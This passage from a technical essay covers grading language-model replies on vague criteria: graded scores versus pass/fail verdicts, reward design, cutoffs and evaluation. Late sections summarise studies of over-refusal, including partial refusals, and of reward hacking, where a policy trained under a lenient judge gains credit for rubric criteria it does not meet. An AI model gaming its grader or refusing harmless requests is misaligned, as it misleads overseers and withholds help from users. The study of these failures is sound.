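A policy trained on these probabilities would gain almost nothing from shortening a reply from 160 words to 80, but a lot from shortening one from 200 to 160. Xie and colleagues' probe has a related limitation. It was trained on yes-or-no labels, so a score of 0.7 means that GPT-4o would probably label the reply "yes", not that the reply meets the criterion to a degree of 0.7.

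Expected ratings are more promising because the judge is asked about degree. But an intermediate value can still come from the judge's uncertainty. If a judge puts equal probability on 1 and 5, the expected rating is 3, the same as for a judge that is certain the reply deserves a 3. The variance distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show why the first judge is uncertain.

To test the link, a developer could have many people grade a set of replies, including versions of the same reply that get longer in small steps. Three comparisons would be useful:

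- The judge's expected ratings should follow the curve of people's mean grades, including the sloping part in the middle.
- If the developer wants the probability of "yes" to stand for a share of people, it should match the share who say yes when asked the same question.
- On precise but difficult criteria, such as a correct maximum dose, the judge may be unsure even though an expert finds nothing borderline. If its probabilities look the same there as on borderline replies, they can't identify vagueness.

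The developer should repeat these checks on requests that weren't used to choose the judge. If the order is right but the curve has the wrong shape, the developer can use people's grades to convert the judge's scores. That won't work well for scores bunched at 0.99, because small differences between them may be noise. Girrbach and colleagues report correlations with human ratings that partly test the first comparison, but these concern overall quality and can't separate borderline replies from difficult ones.

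### Giving the model the degree as an input

All the methods described so far turn a grade into a reward and train the policy to increase it. A developer can instead include the desired degree of the behaviour in the request and train the policy to produce a response that matches it.

*Relative Behavioral Attributes*, an early example from outside language models, let people adjust how a simulated agent moved, for example by asking for softer or faster movement. In 2023, NVIDIA researchers applied a similar idea to text with SteerLM. They trained one model to predict ratings for properties of a response and used it to label many examples. Then they trained a second model to reproduce each response from the request and its ratings, so that users could set the ratings they wanted.

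For a request about roasting a chicken, the training data might pair a verbosity setting of 1 with a 60-word reply and a setting of 4 with a 400-word one. Both replies are useful because each shows what its setting means. This method suits verbosity, where the best value lies between two extremes, and it avoids a reward that keeps rising as replies get shorter.

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to feedback in ordinary words. They argue that a single number can hide important differences. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a reward of 0.8.

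Their method first collects responses and written feedback on them. It then trains the policy to reproduce each response when given the request and the feedback. Afterwards, a user supplies the feedback they would like the response to deserve, such as "correct and about the right length". In theory, the policy learns these probabilities:

P(response, given request and feedback) ∝ P(response, given request) × P(feedback, given request and response)

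The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the original model writes a long reply 80 percent of the time and a short one 20 percent of the time. A reviewer would call the length about right for 10 percent of the long replies and 90 percent of the short ones. Multiplying these rates gives 0.08 for long replies and 0.18 for short ones, so after training, a request for "about the right length" should produce a short reply about 69 percent of the time.

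In a second stage, the policy writes responses to requests that include positive feedback, receives new feedback on those responses and trains on the results. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments their implementation, which they describe as naive, matched or exceeded strong methods based on numerical rewards, including GRPO.

Giving the policy grades as inputs requires fewer assumptions about the scale. The policy can learn what "a bit long" or a setting of 3 looks like without treating the gap between 2 and 3 as equal to the gap between 3 and 4. The labels still have to be consistent, because if some raters call a 200-word reply "a bit long" and others call it "fine", the policy learns a mixture of both standards.

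With this method, someone also has to choose the setting. A developer could fix it for every user, let users change it, or train another model to choose it for each request. The developer could fix caution so that users can't turn it down, but leave verbosity adjustable. Either way, the developer has to check that the settings work on new requests, because a policy trained on few very short replies may write them poorly when a user asks for one.

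## When a yes-or-no decision loses information that matters

Applying a cutoff to a response's grade can only discard information, because a developer can work out the verdict for any cutoff from the grade but can't reverse the process. The loss matters only when a later step depends on how good a pass was or how bad a failure was.

The argument applies only to grades already recorded. Asking raters a yes-or-no question from the start is a different measurement, and for some criteria it may be more reliable than asking for a number.

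The answers about red wine on a carpet show what the loss looks like. Suppose each of the five raters says "yes" to any answer they graded 0.5 or above, and the majority decides. The verdicts for 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words are then 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. This is what a model would gain from shortening its answer:

| Edit | Change in mean grade | Change in majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 800 words to 400 | +0.28 | 0 |
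| 400 words to 200 | +0.32 | +1 |
| 200 words to 100 | +0.22 | 0 |
| 100 words to 50 | +0.08 | 0 |

Cutting an answer from 800 words to 400 earns nothing, while cutting it from 400 to 200 earns the entire reward, even though the two improvements are about the same size. The zeros in the last two rows may be what the developer wants, since they give a model that already writes 200-word answers no reason to keep cutting. A grade can do the same if its membership function reaches 1 at 200 words and stays at 1 for shorter answers.

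### Why identical verdicts teach nothing

The loss is most obvious in training methods that compare responses to the same request, such as GRPO. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the usual formula for a response's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to 0. Suppose a model writes four answers about the carpet, all of them too long, and the grades fall steadily between 400 and 800 words:

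| Words | Grade | Advantage from grades | Verdict | Advantage from verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.24 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.10 | −1.52 | 0 | 0 |

Training on grades makes the shorter answers in this group more likely, but the model learns nothing from the group if it is trained on yes-or-no verdicts. It also learns nothing from verdicts when every answer passes. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the problem is easy to miss because the usual charts of loss and accuracy look stable while the updates stop having any effect.

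Pass-or-fail verdicts produce the largest update when they split evenly. If *k* of the *G* responses in a group pass, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). For a group of eight, this expression equals 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and 0 when none or all of them pass.

If each response in a group of eight has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, all eight get the same verdict in about 66 percent of groups. At a 50 percent chance, this happens in fewer than 1 percent. A cutoff therefore works fairly well while about half the responses pass, but the developer would have to keep moving it as the model improves. The share of requests whose responses get different rewards is worth measuring, and *SCOPE-RL* uses it to show where the model can learn anything from training.

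Grades also have a weakness, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. Four answers with grades of 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71 get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as answers with grades of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If a gap of 0.01 is only noise in the judge's scores, the model will be trained on that noise. Rounding the grades to five levels would remove this difference and keep the larger ones. The developer can also leave out the division, so that small gaps produce small updates.

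### Many votes can make a grade

Yes-or-no answers don't always lose the degree. Suppose five raters agree about how good each carpet answer is, but have different private cutoffs for saying "yes":

| Words | Grade | "Yes" votes with cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Share | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
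| 400 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The share of "yes" votes follows the grade quite closely because each rater compares the answer with a different cutoff on the scale. With many raters whose cutoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share would equal the grade. If all five raters had a cutoff of 0.5, the shares would be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and adding more raters with that cutoff wouldn't change them.

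The majority verdict is always the middle rater's verdict, because at least three of the five raters say "yes" exactly when the grade reaches the middle cutoff, which is 0.5 here. The other four cutoffs have no effect on it. To calculate the share of "yes" votes later, a developer has to store the separate votes, not just the verdict.

Developers don't control people's private cutoffs and rarely know how those cutoffs vary. The share of people who judge a response favourably rises with its grade, but may rise too steeply or too gently. With a language-model judge, the developer can set the cutoffs by asking several questions, such as "Could the user skip a sentence?", "Could the user skip half of it?" and "Is the useful part hard to find?" The number of favourable answers is then a rough grade.

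### What a single cutoff leaves undetermined

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, describes mathematically what pass-or-fail verdicts can hide. In this model, a judge has a hidden score for each response on each criterion and reports only whether the score is above a cutoff. Cole defines a stretch as a change that moves every hidden score towards the cutoff, or away from it, in proportion to its distance from the cutoff. No score crosses the cutoff, so no verdict changes.

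Here is an invented example with a cutoff of 0.6 for "cautious enough". The hidden scores follow a bell curve, and training halves the distance between each score and the cutoff:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden score | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pass (0.6 or above) | 69% | 69% |
| Partly met (0.5 to 0.6) | 15% | 24% |
| Not met (below 0.5) | 16% | 7% |

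The pass rate is 69 percent both times, although the good replies have become worse and the bad ones better. If the good replies had improved and the bad ones had worsened instead, the reckless replies would have become more reckless without changing the reward. When the goal is caution, that increase in recklessness could be the most important change in the training run.

The last two rows show Cole's remedy of keeping a middle grade. A bell curve has two unknowns, its mean and standard deviation. The pass rate gives one equation, so many curves fit it. A second cutoff gives another equation, so only one curve fits both. Cole therefore recommends asking the judge whether the response meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and rewarding these answers with 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the model's assumptions, a fourth or fifth grade removes no further stretches, but one yes-or-no criterion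 in an otherwise graded list brings back a stretch on that criterion.

A change that moves no response across the cutoff leaves the yes-or-no verdicts the same, whatever the distribution of scores. The claim that three grades are enough, however, requires scores to follow bell curves and both cutoffs to stay fixed. Cole measured some drift in the cutoffs, well above what sampling noise would produce.

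To test the theory, Cole trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH and SciBench, two sets of questions with known answers, and on the medical conversations in HealthBench. Another language model judged every response. For MATH and SciBench, Cole fitted the model to the judge's grades on seven criteria, then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for a total of 14 tests across the two datasets.

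Cole compared the grades before and after each stretch by their total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the distance was 0 in all 14 tests, as the theory requires. With three grades, it ranged from about 0.02 to 0.11. A statistical test on 1,024 responses would detect such a change at least 96.5 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. That is a best case, because the test assumes both distributions are known exactly, and a developer would have to estimate them.

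Another part of the theory didn't hold up everywhere. Cole describes ordinary improvement as a change in one shared quality that affects all the criteria together. On MATH and SciBench, this predicted how grades would change during training better than assuming no change. On HealthBench it did worse, with an error of 0.142 in the share of responses at each grade, compared with 0.106 for assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical training may improve different criteria separately. HealthBench is the closest of the three to goals such as "cautious enough", so the theory has the least support on the kind of question where vague goals are common.

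No grading scale can distinguish a real improvement from a new writing style that raises the score on each criterion by the same amount as the improvement would. A confident, flattering tone might do this. Cole constructed two policies whose predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points but whose grades had exactly the same distribution across all seven criteria. Four searches through real training responses found no natural example that matched this closely. Telling such policies apart requires evidence from outside the judge's scores, such as known answers or a person reading the responses.

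The paper has a single author, uses artificial stretches and makes no comparison with human judgements. It gives a good reason to keep a middle grade, which has almost no downside if the judge can use it, but it doesn't show that stretches are a common cause of failure when developers train on pass-or-fail verdicts.

### How merging the middle grade changed a ranking

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested how dropping a middle grade affects the choice of a judge. The judges assessed whether AI agents had planned the right calls to outside tools. They scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four things: the choice of tools, the structure of their inputs, the order of the calls, and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program scored the same four things from 0 to 1 by comparing the plan with a correct one. A judge's alignment is 100 percent if its verdicts always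 match the program's scores.

The researchers then merged the middle grade into the other two and calculated the alignment again:

| Judge | Alignment with three levels | Alignment with two levels | Share of verdicts that were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
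| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B rose from fifth place to first. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The way the researchers merged the grades helped produce this result. They changed each 0.5 to 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and to 1 otherwise. Every 0.5 therefore ended up on the correct side, whichever side the judge would have chosen if forced to. The two judges that used 0.5 most often gained the most from this, and they took the top two places. A developer in a real project doesn't have the correct answers, so they have to treat every 0.5 as a pass or every 0.5 as a fail. The ranking might change less under either rule.

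Verma and colleagues conclude that a 0.5 contains information about which way the judge was leaning, and they recommend keeping all three levels. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the direction came from the program. It does show that the rule for merging a middle grade can determine which judge looks best. However, it covered only six judges, and nobody used their verdicts for training.

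The results also contain some evidence against the middle grade. For both the pair of judges that agreed most and the pair that agreed least, about 95 percent of disagreements involved at least one 0.5. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a 1 where GPT-OSS-20B gave a 0.5 in 18.2 percent of verdicts. Judges may need a clear definition of "partly met" before the middle grade is of much use.

### When a crisp decision is better

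Some limits are exact, such as the 160-character maximum for a text field, but a vague limit can also need a gate if breaking it is serious enough. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, uses such a gate. A response earns partial credit for each criterion it meets, according to the criterion's weight, but if it is confirmed to fall into one of the listed pitfalls, it loses the credit for both its answer and the other criteria.

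Partial credit is also a mistake when a near miss is worthless. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small model to use tools, once with a reward of 1 for exactly the right answer and 0 for anything else, and once with a graded reward for how much the answer's wording overlapped with the correct one. The average scores over five sets of questions were almost the same, 48.0 with the yes-or-no reward and 48.2 with the graded one. The graded reward helped on factual questions but hurt on GSM8K and FinQA, which involve calculation. If the correct answer is "3.2 percent", an answer of "−3.2 percent" shares most of its text but is still wrong. The problem was what the graded reward measured, since word overlap doesn't show how correct an answer is. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also lists partial credit for confidently wrong answers among the predictable failures of rubrics.

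Fine scales can also be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Across all the tasks, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. Even after conversion to a common range, the same model's scores often differed between scales, especially for open-ended writing. A cutoff of 0.7 chosen on one scale may therefore be wrong on another.

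That study is sometimes relevant to the choice between grades and verdicts, but only indirectly. All raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, on all three scales. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers rather than the number of levels, and it had no yes-or-no version. It supports testing a scale before using it, and perhaps preferring 0–5, but gives no reason to reduce a scale to two levels.

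Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to audit than graded scores. If a judge marks a reply about ibuprofen as failing to mention stomach bleeding, anyone can check by reading the reply. A reviewer can disagree with a score of 0.62 for caution but can hardly prove it wrong. Yes-or-no verdicts are also easier to explain to the user or to a colleague who has to fix the model.

The best-documented case for yes-or-no verdicts comes from Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. For each conversation, a language model wrote about 13 small criteria. A judge then answered yes or no for each one, and a model's score was the percentage of criteria it met across the whole benchmark. The researchers ranked 16 models in this way with three different judges, and compared the results with rankings from a single overall score of 1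 to 10:

| Method | Models with the same rank under every pair of judges, at worst | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| Yes-or-no criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
| Yes-or-no criteria after filtering | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

The filtering removed 34.9 percent of the original 12,920 criteria. It dropped those that every model met or none did, those whose verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the same test, and those that the two best models failed but the worst passed. All the judges now gave the same ranking, so a developer could use the cheapest, at about $2.10 for each new model.

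The agreement is perfect partly because the filter used verdicts from the same judges on the same 16 models. The 14 out of 16 before filtering is better evidence. Even then, the overall scores did nearly as well, since their rankings had an average correlation of 0.986 and most disagreements were between models ranked next to each other. Malaquias Junior and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with human judgements, so the judges could agree and all be wrong. The researchers suggest the verdicts might also work as a training reward, but they haven't tested this.

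*Prosa* also doesn't show that two levels are better than three. It compares many small yes-or-no questions with one big question scored on a ten-point scale, so the questions and the scale both change at once. A fairer test would use the same small questions and add "partly" as a third option.

*Prosa* makes a yes-or-no decision on each narrow criterion, then adds up the results. A reply that meets 9 of 13 criteria contributes more than one that meets 4, so the total still reflects how much of the list a reply satisfies. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the same point about training, where a single yes-or-no check allows only two levels of reward, while several checks let a model earn partial credit. With 13 equally weighted criteria, there are 14 possible scores. If the errors in the verdicts are independent, they also tend to average out over the list.

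Combining several yes-or-no criteria gives a graded score only if the criteria fail at different points. "Under 200 words", "not too verbose" and "a suitable length" would probably all change from pass to fail at about the same length. "Under 100 words", "under 200 words" and "under 400 words" would give three steps, though the right limits still depend on the question.

### Working out a cutoff from the costs of mistakes

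Sooner or later somebody has to act. Suppose a medical assistant has drafted a reply to the ibuprofen question, and the system must either show it or hold it back. Let *p* be the probability that the reply is acceptable. The developer needs two costs:

- R, the cost of showing a reckless reply
- H, the cost of holding back an acceptable one

The expected cost of showing the reply is (1 − p) × R, and the expected cost of holding it back is p × H. Showing it is cheaper when:

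p > R / (R + H)

If a reckless reply is nine times as bad as losing a good one, the cutoff is 9 / 10 = 0.9. If it is 19 times as bad, the cutoff rises to 0.95. If the two are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5, which people tend to use when they haven't considered how bad each error is.

A caution grade of 0.7 is a degree and not a 70 percent probability, so the developer has to convert it first. They could take a few hundred graded replies and ask a panel of doctors which ones they would show. These results are invented, with R = 9 and H = 1:

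| Caution grade | Replies the panel would show | Expected cost of showing | Expected cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 60% | 3.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 92% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 98% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The cutoff is 0.7, the lowest grade at which showing the reply has the lower expected loss. If R were 19, showing a reply from the third row would have an expected loss of 1.52, and the cutoff would move to 0.8. A developer who kept the grades could make this change without new ratings, but one who stored only whether each grade was at least 0.5 would have to collect the ratings again.

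R and H are hard to estimate, and people will disagree about them. But any cutoff implies a ratio between the two, and writing that ratio down at least lets others object to it. Someone who chooses 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale is still accepting the replies in the first row, four in ten of which the panel would hold back.

The system may also have a third option, such as sending the reply to a pharmacist to check. If a check adds a loss of 0.5 and always leads to the right decision, it has the lowest expected loss for the first three rows, while showing the reply unchecked has the lowest for the last row. Holding the reply back has the lowest expected loss when its chance of being acceptable is below 50 percent. Choosing among three actions requires two cutoffs, so a single stored yes-or-no verdict isn't enough.

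Sometimes reviewers have time to check only some of an assistant's replies. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies this situation with answers to maths questions. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 replies a day, its judge says "no" to 120 of them, and the reviewers can read 50. The verdicts don't show which 50 to read, but if the judge gave grades, the reviewers could read the 50 replies with the lowest grades.

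For this reason, Gulati and Wunder use the judge's probability of "yes" as a baseline instead of its yes-or-no verdict, and compare it with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. One of their results shows that the order among the worst answers can matter. With Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school maths, the two scores ranked the full set of answers about equally well. But when reviewers could check only 5 percent of the answers, the probe's ranking caught 40.2 percent of the errors and the judge's caught 30.8 percent. These figures don't carry over to vague goals, because right and wrong are precise in maths, but answers still need to be ranked when the goal is vague.

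### Should the developer keep the grade?

These questions should settle most cases:

- **Would anyone prefer one failing response to another?** If an 800-word answer is worse than a 400-word one, keep the grade. If a message of 161 characters is as useless as one of 300, a verdict is enough.
- **Does a later step average, rank or compare the scores?** Reward models, GRPO and review queues all do, and each can use differences that a cutoff would remove.
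- **Are the differences larger than the noise?** If repeated grades for the same response often differ by 0.2, a scale with steps of 0.01 is pointless, but three to five levels may still work.
- **Can a small, concrete question replace the grade?** "Does the reply mention stomach bleeding?" needs only a yes or no. A developer who asks ten such questions should add up the answers before applying any cutoff to the total.
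- **Could the costs change?** A new group of users, a stricter policy or a smaller review team would each move the cutoff, and only stored grades let the developer move it without new ratings.
- **Is some failure unacceptable however good the rest is?** That calls for a veto on that one criterion, with grades for everything else.

The pass-or-fail cutoff belongs at the point where someone has to act, after the developer has combined the grades across raters and criteria. Training usually doesn't need one. For a release decision or a filter on individual replies, the system can apply the cutoff last and store the grade with the verdict, so people can later see whether a reply failed narrowly or badly.

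## Checking the trained model and tracing failures

A rising reward is weak evidence that a model has improved, because training is designed to raise it. The model may be writing better replies, or it may be writing replies that the judge overrates. To find out which, the developer needs people's grades for what the trained model writes:

1. Before training, set aside some requests along with people's grades for sample responses to them. Don't use these to train the reward model, choose the judge or set a cutoff.
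2. After training, and ideally at several points along the way, have the model answer the same requests and ask people to grade the answers. Mix in some of the old responses, without showing which are which.
3. Compare the whole distribution of grades before and after, as well as the average.
4. Repeat the comparison for each type of request.

The average can improve while the worst replies become more common. Here are invented grades for "cautious enough":

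| Grade | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 8% | 6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 45% | 25% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20% | 50% |

The mean score, estimated from the midpoint of each range, rises from 0.65 to 0.70, but five times as many replies fall in the bottom group. If the behaviour being graded is caution, the increase in low-scoring replies could be a good reason not to release the model.

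Comparing types of request takes more grades. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two average grades, each from 200 independent replies, has a standard error of 0.03. With 40 replies of each type, the standard error is 0.07, so a fall of 0.05 on one type could easily be noise.

The effort is worthwhile because training often improves replies to some kinds of request and worsens replies to others. Liu and colleagues trained seven models that all improved overall on HealthBench. But on the 132 requests labelled "emergent", which concern medical emergencies, all seven scored lower than the untrained model, by 0.011 to 0.063. Five also did worse on requests labelled "simple". Some of these drops are small enough to be chance, but a developer would want people to read the emergency replies before trusting the overall gain.

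### Checking length

Length is easy to measure, so it is a sensible place to start with verbosity. Liu and colleagues recorded it on 1,000 HealthBench questions for models trained with different judges:

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Mean characters | Reached 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
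| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

The test cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 4,000 characters, so many of the long answers would have been longer. The cutoff also affects the scores. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored lower than the untrained model in this test, but with a limit of 8,192 tokens and the full set of English questions, it scored 0.322 against the untrained model's 0.257. A developer who saw only those two scores would have no reason to suspect a problem with length.

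The length penalty cut the mean answer length from 3,869 characters to 1,815 without lowering the score. However, the 1,024-token limit puts long answers at a disadvantage by cutting off their endings. Under the looser limit, the model trained with GPT-4o mini and no penalty scored 0.339, but Liu and colleagues give no matching score for the penalised model. The penalty may therefore have made the answers worse in a way this test couldn't detect. Also, no one asked people whether the answers were too verbose.

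A fixed penalty is itself a crude specification of "not too verbose". Like a word limit, it applies equally to every request, so 100 useful words cost as much as 100 words of padding. These invented grades, for quick factual questions and for requests to compare products such as mortgages, show what can happen:

| | Quick facts: not too verbose | Quick facts: complete enough | Comparisons: not too verbose | Comparisons: complete enough |
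|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| With the penalty | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If quick answers and comparisons are equally common, the average grade for verbosity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But the quick answers are still too long, and the comparisons now leave out things people need. A larger penalty would make the comparisons worse, and a smaller one would make the quick answers worse. It would be better to replace the penalty with grades for how well each answer's length suits the request.

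### Reading two refusal rates together

A model can be too cautious or not cautious enough, so testing its caution requires both harmless requests that sound dangerous and requests that are actually dangerous. OR-Bench and XSTest are common sources of the harmless requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 requests from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate.

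Indirect refusals matter because a model can withhold help without openly refusing. The judge's instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) count a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but gives only surface-level advice and leaves out the core of what the user asked for. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which describes a method for making models safer, reports partial refusals separately. These are its results on harmless requests from the hard part of OR-Bench:

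| Model | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 71.57% | 2.20% | 26.23% |
| After ordinary training on example responses | 59.13% | 0.98% | 39.88% |
| After the UpSafe°C method | 60.19% | 9.70% | 30.11% |

If only full refusals count, the UpSafe°C model's refusal rate looks much closer to the original model's than to that of the model with ordinary training. If partial refusals count too, its refusal rate is 39.8 percent, almost the same as the 40.9 percent for ordinary training. Some partial refusals may still give users what they need, so people should grade a sample of them.

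Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open models. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response. Five of the models had these rates on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
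| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These models are old, but they show how to read the two rates. Qwen does better than Llama on both, so Llama's extra refusals bring no benefit. Airavata refuses two in five harmless requests and still complies with more than a tenth of the harmful ones, which suggests that it has trouble telling the two apart, a problem that more refusals wouldn't fix.

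Falcon and DeepSeek each do better on one rate, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and what share of requests are harmful. If an unsafe response counts as nine penalty points and a needless refusal as one, then with 100 harmful requests in 1,000, Falcon's expected penalty is about 85 points and DeepSeek's is about 270. With only 10 harmful requests in 1,000, the penalties are about 94 and 29, so DeepSeek is the better choice. Real penalties would differ, because models are less likely to refuse ordinary harmless requests than the ones in OR-Bench.

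Across the 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.032, so knowing one rate barely helps predict the other. This is a comparison between models, and changing how a single model is trained can still lower one rate and raise the other.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found that refusal rates differed widely between topics. On a benchmark of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of harmless requests overall, but 16.32 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people. Two judges from different companies gave similar over-refusal rates but substantially different harmful compliance rates. This is a reason to check a sample of the supposedly safe responses as well as the refusals.

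Neither rate measures how cautious a reply is. A reply to the ibuprofen question that mentions only an upset stomach isn't a refusal, and a judge might well call it safe. The developer still needs people to grade replies like that.

### When the training judge is too easily satisfied

If the judge's scores rise and people's grades don't, the judge may be giving credit for things the replies don't contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this grows during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with yes-or-no rubrics. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same replies, but its scores weren't used in training.

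Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to mark as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

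By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's new credit was for criteria that the whole panel marked as failed. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge scored 0.316 at step 450.

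The wrong credits were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers. The judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion, only implied the required claim, or covered the right topic without making the exact claim. For example, a lenient judge might accept "ibuprofen can upset your stomach" for a criterion that requires a warning about bleeding. Both training judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many.

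The panel's verdicts can be wrong. The researchers compared its unanimous rejections with medical and science experts' verdicts on a different set of responses. The panel scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. A developer can use such a panel for frequent checks and have people review a smaller sample.

A good judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out an important fault. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

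| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance led the model to keep adding material, but they didn't test a rebalanced rubric. When judging without a rubric, the panel was also instructed to favour a short, accurate response over a long list with several errors, which may have strengthened its preference for the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

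It is therefore worth having people grade the trained model's replies on overall quality as well as against the list, even if comparing the two sets of grades before training showed no gaps in the list.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using another judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and a program calculates how probable the same responses would be without it. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This method can't detect faults that the rubric omits, because the rubric defines its target.

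### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without replacing the judge. At each training step, they removed a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only some of the time. They graded all responses to a request on the same criteria, so the rewards were still comparable, and they always used the full rubric for testing.

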